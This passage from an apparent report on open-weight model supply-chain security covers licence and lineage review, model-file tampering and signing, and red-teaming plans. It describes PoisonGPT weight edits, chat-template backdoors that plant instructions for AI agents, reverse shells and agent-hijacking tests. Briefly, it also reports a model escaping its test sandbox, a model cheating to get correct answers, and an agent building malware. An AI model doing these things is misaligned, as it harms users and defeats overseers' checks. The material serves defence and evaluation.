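The insurer can get much less of this from the open-weight model's developer, which has made it no promises and won't explain which controls it has. The developer could still put its reputation behind its public statements by signing them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes that developers publish signed claims about their models, so that anyone who finds a false claim can trust its developer less in future. The insurer wouldn't get its money back, but it would know whose statement it had relied on.

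## Licence and lineage review in the case of Cursor's Composer 2

When Anysphere announced Composer 2 in March 2026, it praised the model's coding ability but didn't mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5. A customer could easily have concluded that Anysphere had trained the model from scratch. Licence and lineage reviews should catch this kind of omission. Lawyers review the licence to work out what a firm may do with a model and what it must do in return, and engineers review the lineage to trace the earlier models it came from. Firms need both reviews because the terms attached to a model can also bind people who use later models built on it.

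### How an outsider found the base model

A developer who posts online as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours of the launch. Fynn ran a proxy, a program that sits between an application and its server and records the traffic between them. One recorded request contained Composer 2's internal name, which VentureBeat gives as accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. In that name, "kimi-k2p5" is the base model, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date, 17 March.

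This discovery depended on an oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, the previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. If Anysphere had given the model a neutral name, Fynn's recording would not have shown where the model came from.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the finding the same day. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission a mistake, and the company promised to name the base model next time. In the 20 March statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 provide the foundation.

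Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month as the episode, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

The technical report also gives a rare account of how an adopter chose a base model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5 on three tests. Kimi did best on factual coding knowledge, scoring 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best on the other two, which measured how well a model keeps track of a file through many edits and how well it predicts Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi for its generally strong results and its efficiency on the company's infrastructure. Like DoorDash's coding benchmark, these tests measure ability and would expose a backdoor only by chance.

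Robinson's "quarter" is a share of computing power, not a measure of how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. The other three quarters, used mostly for code, could greatly change how the model programs but leave its treatment of other subjects almost unchanged.

### Whether Cursor complied with the licence

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive licence whose main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. A Hacker News comment from January 2026 quotes the one clause Moonshot added. If a commercial product uses the model or a derivative work and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the user interface. Apart from the version number, the wording matches Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.

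Cursor was earning about $2 billion a year, according to the newsletter Natural 20. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's monthly revenue threshold. Composer 2 was a derivative work regardless of how much extra training it had received. On a plain reading of the public licence, Cursor should have displayed the name.

But Cursor may have had different terms, since a copyright owner can agree a separate contract with one customer. Moonshot said that Cursor's access through Fireworks AI was part of an "authorized commercial partnership", but did not say whether that partnership waived the display rule. Moonshot was the company entitled to complain, and it congratulated Cursor instead, so the legal risk to Cursor was probably small. Cursor's customers could not have known that at the launch, because they didn't know about the licence.

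### What a licence review covers

Moonshot released the weights of a larger model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026 under a stricter licence. Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence and consistently describes the model as "open weight", not "open source".

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed, but some companies must first sign a separate agreement |
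| Who must negotiate | Nobody | Companies that sell access to models, if group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months |
| Who must display the model's name | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Same thresholds |
| Exemptions from these rules | None | Internal use, and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners |
| What copies must include | Copyright notice and licence text | Same |
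| Warranty and liability | None | None, and the disclaimer also covers the model's outputs |

Under the K3 terms, an arrangement like Cursor's would be exempt from the display rule if the host was a certified partner.

Suppose a company with revenue of $300 million a year builds an assistant on Kimi K3 and puts it inside accounting software that earns $4 million a month. The software falls below the thresholds for the display rule, and Moonshot AI's definition of "Model as a Service" excludes products that embed the model in specific features. So the company only has to keep the notices.

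Suppose a subsidiary then starts selling customers direct access to a language model and lets them control the prompts. This counts as Model as a Service, and the $20 million test covers the whole group's revenue, even if the new service earns only $10,000 a month. The company would now need Moonshot's agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, apparently including the assistant it already sells. The clause applies even if the subsidiary's service doesn't run on K3. A review of the assistant alone would miss this, so reviewers have to check affiliates too and repeat the review when the business changes.

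The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Still, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through one marketplace on release day. A firm that rents K3 from one of them should ask whether the provider is a certified partner, since the firm's own exemption may depend on it.

Some licences also limit what people may use a model for. The licence for Google's Gemma models, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), prohibited sexually explicit uses, including sexual chatbots. This restriction could matter to a romance publisher considering fine-tuning Gemma on its catalogue.

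Gemma's licence also required anyone who passed on the model, or a model derived from it, to include a copy of the agreement. One model licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences, has a broader requirement that covers any product or service that uses the model, "including another AI model". A firm selling a product built on such a model would have to give customers the agreement, which would probably tell them the base model. If Moonshot had put such a clause in Kimi K2.5's licence, Cursor's customers might have learned the base model this way.

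The last check is for warranties and indemnities. Under both Kimi licences, Moonshot gives no warranty that the model is free of other people's copyrighted material, and no indemnity if somebody sues. The sums can be large. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) describes the case in which Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, after the court held that training on their books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. An adopter that never held the books would be in a much better position than the developer, but it might still have to pay lawyers or replace the model at short notice.

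### How licence terms disappear

A licence review goes wrong if the licence on the model's page isn't the one that applies. A firm needs the model's lineage to check which licence does.

Most derived models start from a parent model's weights. A developer may fine-tune them, continue the original training on new data, or quantise them (store each weight less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper machines). A model distilled from another model's outputs need not contain any of that model's weights. Lineages can run to several generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that had gone through at least two rounds of derivation received 7% of downloads on Hugging Face.

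Whoever uploads a derived model chooses its licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with their parents and found that the licence had changed in 14.98% of cases. The changes were mainly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When Gemma's licence changed, it was most often to Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions. If each generation had the same independent chance of a licence change, about 39% of models three generations from their ancestor would have had at least one.

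More licence terms are lost when programmers build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not. Only 0.4% of projects kept the terms of licences written for machine learning.

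*Don't Trust the Label*, a later paper from the same research group, follows 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It reports that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive terms survived from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. One widely used text model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache-2.0 label, but of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

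Permissive labels can be unreliable too. The MIT and Apache licences require people to pass on the licence text, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with permissive labels did not include it. A missing licence text is usually easier to fix than a wrong label, because the adopter can ask the uploader to add it.

These figures measure labels, so they are not rates of lawbreaking. Lawyers disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Many software projects contain only a model's name and download the model when they run, so they may not be distributing it. The results also depend heavily on the choice of rules. When the 2025 study applied a European Commission compatibility table that lacks the newer machine learning licences, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. The chain study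 could include only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

Even so, the direction is consistent enough to matter. A permissive label on a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that its ancestors had permissive licences, but a restrictive label is unlikely to be accidental. Reviewers should read the licence on each declared ancestor's page, though this will miss any ancestor the uploader didn't declare.

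### Testing whether one model derives from another

If nobody has declared a model's parent, or the declaration looks doubtful, an adopter can compare the model with a suspected parent. Engineers who have the weights of both models can compare them directly, because light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. If they have only hosted access to the model, they have to compare outputs.

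Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test of this kind. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model still makes many of the same small choices as its parent. The tester:

1. picks a suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated models as controls
2. writes many short random prompts that have no obvious next word
3. records each model's most likely next token for every prompt
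4. counts how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control
5. concludes that the suspect is derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If the figures were 330 and 310, the result would be inconclusive. The test needs controls because any two models trained on English text will agree fairly often.

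Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. Its precision was 90–95%, so 5–10% of the derivations it reported were wrong. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of the real ones. Precision depends on how common real derivations are among the pairs tested, so a firm that checked one model against hundreds of unlikely parents would get a higher share of false alarms.

It is doubtful whether the test would have identified Composer 2. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy further training can erase the similarities, and Cursor did a lot of it. A Cursor customer also couldn't easily send the model a bare prompt, because the product adds its own instructions and files. The test was also not designed to catch people who deliberately disguise a model's origin, for example by adding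 noise to its outputs.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that produces a list of likely relatives instead of a yes-or-no answer. It moves candidates that are unusually similar to the target onto the list, then repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out. If the tester chooses a confidence level of, say, 95%, the list should include every true relative at least 95% of the time. This helps an adopter that suspects several ancestors, though the list can contain only models the tester compared.

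Neither kind of test settles every question about lineage. Two models can give similar answers because they learned from similar data, or because one was trained to imitate the other, which is called distillation. An adopter that found a strong resemblance between a Chinese model and Claude, for example, would still have to find out whether the cause was copied weights, distillation or overlapping training text.

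### The September 2026 distillation advisory

In September 2026, three US agencies made allegations about the lineage of many of the most popular open-weight models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies got around geographical restrictions and terms of use by sending requests through intermediaries. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. All three base models Cursor had compared came from the accused companies.

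The accusation has some earlier support. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also has the account records.

Some details in the advisory are harder to accept. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. An adopter should therefore record the advisory, with its date and source, as an allegation about a model's lineage rather than an established list of ancestors.

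China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This description of distillation is right, and the agencies also call the technique legitimate and useful. Cursor used a form of it for Composer 2, training extra layers to imitate the main model's predictions so that the product would respond faster. The dispute is over whether the Chinese companies had permission to use the American models' outputs this way.

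An adopter that downloaded Kimi K3 was not a party to any agreement between Moonshot and Anthropic, so the accusation probably doesn't make the adopter's use of the model unlawful. But the accusation could still lead customers to refuse products built on a model named in the advisory, or lead the government to restrict such models. The adopter would get no compensation under Moonshot's licence in either case.

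The allegation also matters to any firm that uses Fable 5 to check K3's output, because the two models may make some of the same mistakes. The firm could test this by measuring how often both make the same error on the same task.

### From ancestry to behaviour

In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Another model's coding and mathematics answers plausibly contain few refusals, so a model trained on them would learn few. But an adopter can measure how often a model refuses without knowing how it was trained.

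The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to users they suspect of distillation, so that the data is less useful. A model trained on such answers could learn these deliberate errors without its developer or any adopter knowing. The most likely result is a slightly less capable model.

Lineage is most useful for deciding what to test. Once Cursor's customers knew that Composer 2 descended from Kimi K2.5, they could look up every reported weakness in Kimi K2.5 and check whether Composer 2 shared it. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a company that finds a fault in a base model could use their lineage test to identify which of its other models descend from that base. The fault may not have survived later training, so each descendant needs to be checked for it separately.

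A complete lineage record with every licence in order wouldn't show whether any of the models had a backdoor. Undisclosed ancestry doesn't suggest a backdoor either, as Cursor had ordinary commercial reasons for not disclosing its use of Kimi. A lineage test could also be falsely reassuring. If someone added a backdoor to a copy of Kimi K2.5 and uploaded it with the correct licence and parent model listed, the copy would answer nearly every prompt as the original does, and the test would correctly identify it as derived from Kimi K2.5.

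## Checking the model file, from PoisonGPT to model signing

In 2023 Mithril Security showed how easily someone could pass off an altered copy of a well-known model as the original. Its researchers took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real one, and called it PoisonGPT.

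### What PoisonGPT's benchmark score showed

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used a published method to change a single fact in a trained model. The edited model answered other questions much as before. When they tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A hub that screened uploads with this benchmark would almost certainly have treated the two models the same.

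This isn't surprising, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with moon landings. A general knowledge test would have done only slightly better. If it had 1,000 questions and one was about the first moon landing, the edit would have lowered the score by 0.1 percentage points, and few people would investigate such a small drop. Comparing the two models' answers one by one would have exposed the edit, but a tester who has the original model can simply compare the files.

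The experiment tested one edited fact on one benchmark, so larger alterations might well affect scores more. Mithril also had a commercial interest in the problem, because it was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. The impersonation was fairly crude. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under EleutherAI's name, so the trick depended on somebody misreading the account name. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI but didn't disclose that the model had been tampered with. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril said publicly that the model was malicious.

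### Three risks in a downloaded file

An adopter that downloads a model faces three separate risks:

- **Code that runs on loading.** The download includes a program, and the adopter's computer runs it when someone loads the model. It can steal passwords before the model has written a word.
- **Substitution.** The adopter asks for one model and gets another, perhaps because the names are similar or because a different person now controls the account.
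- **Altered weights.** The download contains a working model, but someone has changed its weights and so its behaviour.

PoisonGPT combined substitution with altered weights. It contained no malicious code, so a malware scanner would have found nothing. In most incidents researchers reported in 2026, attackers put malicious code in the download and either left the weights unchanged or omitted them.

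### Malicious code on model hubs

Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. But a model in safetensors can still come with separate Python files, which Hugging Face's Transformers library will run if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

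Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners, including ones from JFrog and Protect AI. Many scanners list the functions that a pickle file would call and compare them with a list of dangerous or permitted functions. This catches known tricks, but no list is complete. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built test files that evaded ten scanners. *ShadowPickle* also cites two earlier searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among 760,000, or about one in 8,400, and the other found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The searches used different samples and detectors, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the problem grew or shrank.

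On 7 May 2026, security researchers found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names fit one of two automatically generated patterns. An adopter that judged safety by popularity would have trusted this model.

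A larger campaign began in September. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, spread across seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular one contained a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, and no model. Hugging Face removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and they missed what the Python code did.

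In November, JFrog's researchers traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent that was building and uploading credential-stealing repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no sign of real victims. But Hugging Face had given no warning about one of the fakes.

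Keeping trust_remote_code off is sensible but has not always been enough. In June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off (SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026)). An adopter can limit the damage from flaws like this by first loading every new model on a machine with no passwords, customer data or network connection. If the model needs its own Python files, a programmer can read them, since they are ordinary source code.

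### Backdoors outside the weights

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files. GGUF is a format that packs weights and settings into one file, usually so that people can run a compressed model on their own computers. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about one in 45,000 was malicious. Hugging Face has since blocked all five (Dobler, 2026, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*).

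The attackers had altered the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. In one campaign, this created a backdoor without changing the weights. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

File checks can find this kind of backdoor because a reviewer can open the template and read both the trigger phrase and the hidden instruction. Düzgün has published a tool that detects suspicious templates and rebuilds a clean file with the same weights. But the scan could not have found a backdoor in the weights themselves, so its count of five covers only one type of attack on the hub.

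In the other campaign, the attacker uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a malicious program hidden in a part of the file that normal software ignores. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that started the program. A company that read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. If the company's software later fetched the latest version automatically, a malicious template would have replaced the one the company had checked.

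### Reused account names

An attacker can use an organisation's real account name, rather than a misspelled one, if that name becomes available. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the name again and upload a new model at the old address. Any software that still loaded the model by name would then download the new model's files.

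This could happen without interrupting the adopter's software, so nobody would have a reason to look at it. When one company buys another, it may move the models to its own account, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered several models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects back to whoever planted it and lets them run commands. The reverse shell gave them access to the environment where the service ran the model, and they then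 removed the code from the repository. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses an attacker could claim. These were demonstrations, so the numbers show how much was exposed, not how much was attacked. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

Their first recommendation is version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the newest. Hugging Face identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents. An attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the pinned version, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model without warning. Pinning would also have protected an adopter from the template change on 26 November. Better still, an adopter can keep its own copy of the files and stop depending on the hub.

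### How hashing and signing work

Pinning guarantees that an adopter keeps getting the same files, but not that the developer made them. A hash helps only if it comes from a trustworthy source. If the hash is on the same web page as the model, someone who takes over the page can replace both. AI agents hacked the model hub Hugging Face earlier in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*), although that doesn't by itself mean anyone altered a model.

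A digital signature solves this by tying the hashes to a secret that the hub doesn't hold. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way of doing this for models in June 2025. Under the specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe, the developer:

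1. calculates a hash for each file in the release, including weights, settings and tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens)
2. writes a list, or manifest, of the files and their hashes
3. signs the manifest with its private key
4. publishes the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model.

The adopter then:

1. obtains the developer's public key, or the identity it signs under, from somewhere other than the download page
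2. checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to that developer
3. calculates the hash of each downloaded file again
4. rejects the model if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

One signature covers the whole release because changing any file changes its hash, and changing the manifest to match makes the signature invalid. Hashing DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights for the check would take only about 11 minutes if each weight takes up one byte and the computer hashes a gigabyte per second.

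Developers can sign with keys they already have or through Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account the signer logs into, such as a company email account. With Sigstore, developers don't have to store a private key for years. The adopter has to specify which account it expects, since anyone can open an account and produce a valid signature under their own name.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that many organisations sign some files, such as the weights, but not templates and configuration files, which people often change later. An attacker could then alter the template without invalidating the signature. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers both, but models in other formats usually keep the template in a separate file. Signing the entire release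 and checking the signature whenever the model starts would close this gap.

### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue using the OpenSSF format, and HiddenLayer lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting the standard. But signature checking lags behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that adopters still have to arrange the check themselves when they download a model, though Red Hat ships a tool that can check signatures automatically before a model starts.

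If the developer hasn't signed a model, the adopter can record the files' hashes on the day it downloads them and compare them later. The payroll company with DeepSeek-R1 makes this comparison every quarter. It would find out if an intruder had altered its copy, but not if the files were already wrong when it downloaded them.

The developer usually signs the full-size weights, but many people run a smaller, quantised version that somebody else made. Quantising changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever quantised the model could sign the new files, but that would show only who released them, not whether they were faithfully compressed from the original.

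The adopter could check the compressed file by compressing the original weights and comparing hashes, if it knew exactly how the other person had compressed them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for this information in 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found a complete record in none. The main omission was the computing environment, such as the compiler settings, which can slightly change the result. GGUF has no field for this. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. So the problem is mostly poor record-keeping, and an adopter can avoid it by compressing the signed weights in-house.

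Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches the model. An adopter should check the signature before training, then sign the fine-tuned model and record the base model's hashes.

### AI bills of materials

A signature covers a model's finished files, while an AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into them. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by ralphbean for developers of the OpenSSF signing software, describes it as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies. A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have listed Kimi K2.5 as its base model, so Cursor's customers could have learned this without anyone intercepting Cursor's network traffic.

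In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin cited a US government call for such lists. The House committee chairmen recommended one in November 2026, though their recommendation isn't law. In its voluntary guidance for auditors, the Cloud Security Alliance also expects developers to list their components.

The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which began as formats for listing the parts of ordinary software. According to Sharif, who has drafted a proposed internet standard on the subject, both record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. How much an adopter can check depends on the entry:

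| Entry | What an adopter can check |
|---|---|
| Model files | Whether their hashes match the list |
| Software libraries | Which versions are installed, if the adopter runs the model itself |
| Base model | Whether the model resembles the named parent, with some risk of error |
| Training datasets | What a public dataset contains, but not whether the developer used it or added anything else |
| Training method | Very little |

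The Coalition for Secure AI similarly distinguishes integrity claims (this is the file that a named party vouches for) from provenance claims (someone made this model by a certain process). A developer can sign both. The adopter can test the integrity claim by hashing the file, but for most provenance claims the signature only proves who made the claim.

Outsiders can sometimes verify how ordinary software was built by rebuilding it themselves. Liu and Tsai note that independent rebuilds can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used operating system, byte for byte. Huynh and Hardouin argue that reproducing a large model exactly is practically impossible, even if the developer publishes everything, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights. Retraining the model would also often cost too much.

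Sharif proposes signed records at every stage, from the training data to the model's answers. These would make it much harder to swap a dataset unnoticed or lie about it later. But if someone had already slipped poisoned documents into a dataset, the developer would sign a record of the poisoned dataset. The bill of materials would correctly name the dataset without revealing that it was poisoned.

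### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone signed them with a particular private key. The adopter also has to know that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it.

This would have stopped PoisonGPT. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B and an adopter had checked for EleutherAI's signature, the altered weights would have produced a different hash and the check would have failed. Mithril could not have signed the altered weights as EleutherAI without EleutherAI's private key. It could have signed them as "EleuterAI", but that would have fooled only an adopter that copied the expected name from the fake page. The check would have worked even if the adopter didn't know that any fact was false, which makes it a far better integrity check than a benchmark.

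The same check gives different results depending on when somebody made the change:

| What happened | Does the developer's signature check out? |
|---|---|
| An outsider edited the weights after release and uploaded a copy | No |
| Someone registered a deleted account name and uploaded another model | No |
| An attacker changed the chat template after release | No, if the signature covers the template |
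| Poisoned web pages got into the training data | Yes |
| An employee trained a backdoor into the model before release | Yes |
| The developer's management ordered the backdoor | Yes |
| An outsider stole the private key and signed an altered model | Yes |

If EleutherAI had made the moon-landing edit itself before signing, it would have calculated the hash from the edited weights, and every adopter's hash would have matched. Hashing works the same way whatever the model does. A signature also can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental flaw present at release, because the adopter receives both exactly as the developer signed them.

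Signing is still useful if somebody finds the backdoor later. Adopters could compare hashes to find out within minutes whether they had the affected version. The developer could not plausibly claim that an outsider had altered the file after release, unless someone had stolen its signing key. Finding the backdoor would require testing the model's behaviour or examining its weights.

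## Behavioural red-teaming of DeepSeek and Kimi models

An adopter could verify every file of DeepSeek-R1 without learning that the model writes less secure code when a request mentions Tibet. Outside researchers discovered this through behavioural red-teaming, which requires nothing from the developer except a copy of the model or access to it. US government testers have used similar methods on Chinese models since 2025 and have published enough detail for an adopter to repeat much of their testing.

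### Building the exercise

Suppose a travel agency wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings and issues refunds of up to $200. It plans to fine-tune Kimi K2.6, which DoorDash uses in its code reviewer. Before approving the model, a small team spends three weeks attacking it.

The team begins with a list of what could go wrong and who might cause it. One threat is agent hijacking, a term NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses for attacks that put malicious instructions into data an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a customer could hide a line of white text in an email telling the assistant to refund a stranger's booking. For each threat, the team chooses a test and a threshold for passing it.

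| Threat | Test | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An email hijacks the assistant | 600 emails with planted instructions | No wrongful refunds or leaked bookings |
| A user gets help with a scam | 300 malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks | Useful help with fewer than 3% |
| The assistant gives a government's preferred account of a dispute | 200 questions, each in English, Chinese and Spanish | A manager accepts or rejects each slanted answer |
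| Some customers get worse service | 500 complaints in two versions that differ only in the customer's nationality | Refund rates within 3 percentage points |

The team should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose numbers the model has already met. CAISI publishes rates and comparisons but no pass marks, so adopters must set their own. The threshold for hijacking is strict here because the assistant can move money. If an employee approved every refund, the agency might accept a few failures.

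To test hijacking safely, the team needs a simulated booking system. CAISI earlier used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and encounters a hostile instruction in the data, and the testers record whether it follows that instruction. The team also has to keep the simulation isolated from real systems. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, as Khanna (2026) recounted in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce.

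People run out of ideas, so red teams also use automated attackers, which are programs that write an attack, observe how the model responds, change the wording and try again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), combined an automated attacker with 31 publicly available hijacking attacks. CAISI tried the public attacks on four malicious tasks, delivering them through emails, calendar events and documents. It picked the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios, then measured how often that attack worked on a separate set.

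The separate set prevents lucky attacks from looking better than they are. Suppose all 31 attacks really work 10% of the time and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. There is about a 75% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times, and so appear to work at least 25% of the time.

The team then needs a way to grade thousands of results. Hijacking is fairly easy to grade because the simulated system shows whether money moved. Testers often use another language model to grade written answers. CAISI's graders counted how often GLM-5.2 complied fully with a malicious request. They also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may answer without refusing and still write nothing useful. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

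Graders can miss important behaviour if they look only at the final answer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the Zhipu model violated its instructions. A grader that checked only for correct answers would have recorded those attempts as successes.

Graders also raise false alarms, which matters most when the behaviour is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 50 harmless answers and at most 10 harmful ones. Someone at the agency has to read all the flagged answers before deciding whether the model has passed.

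### Repeating the tests after fine-tuning

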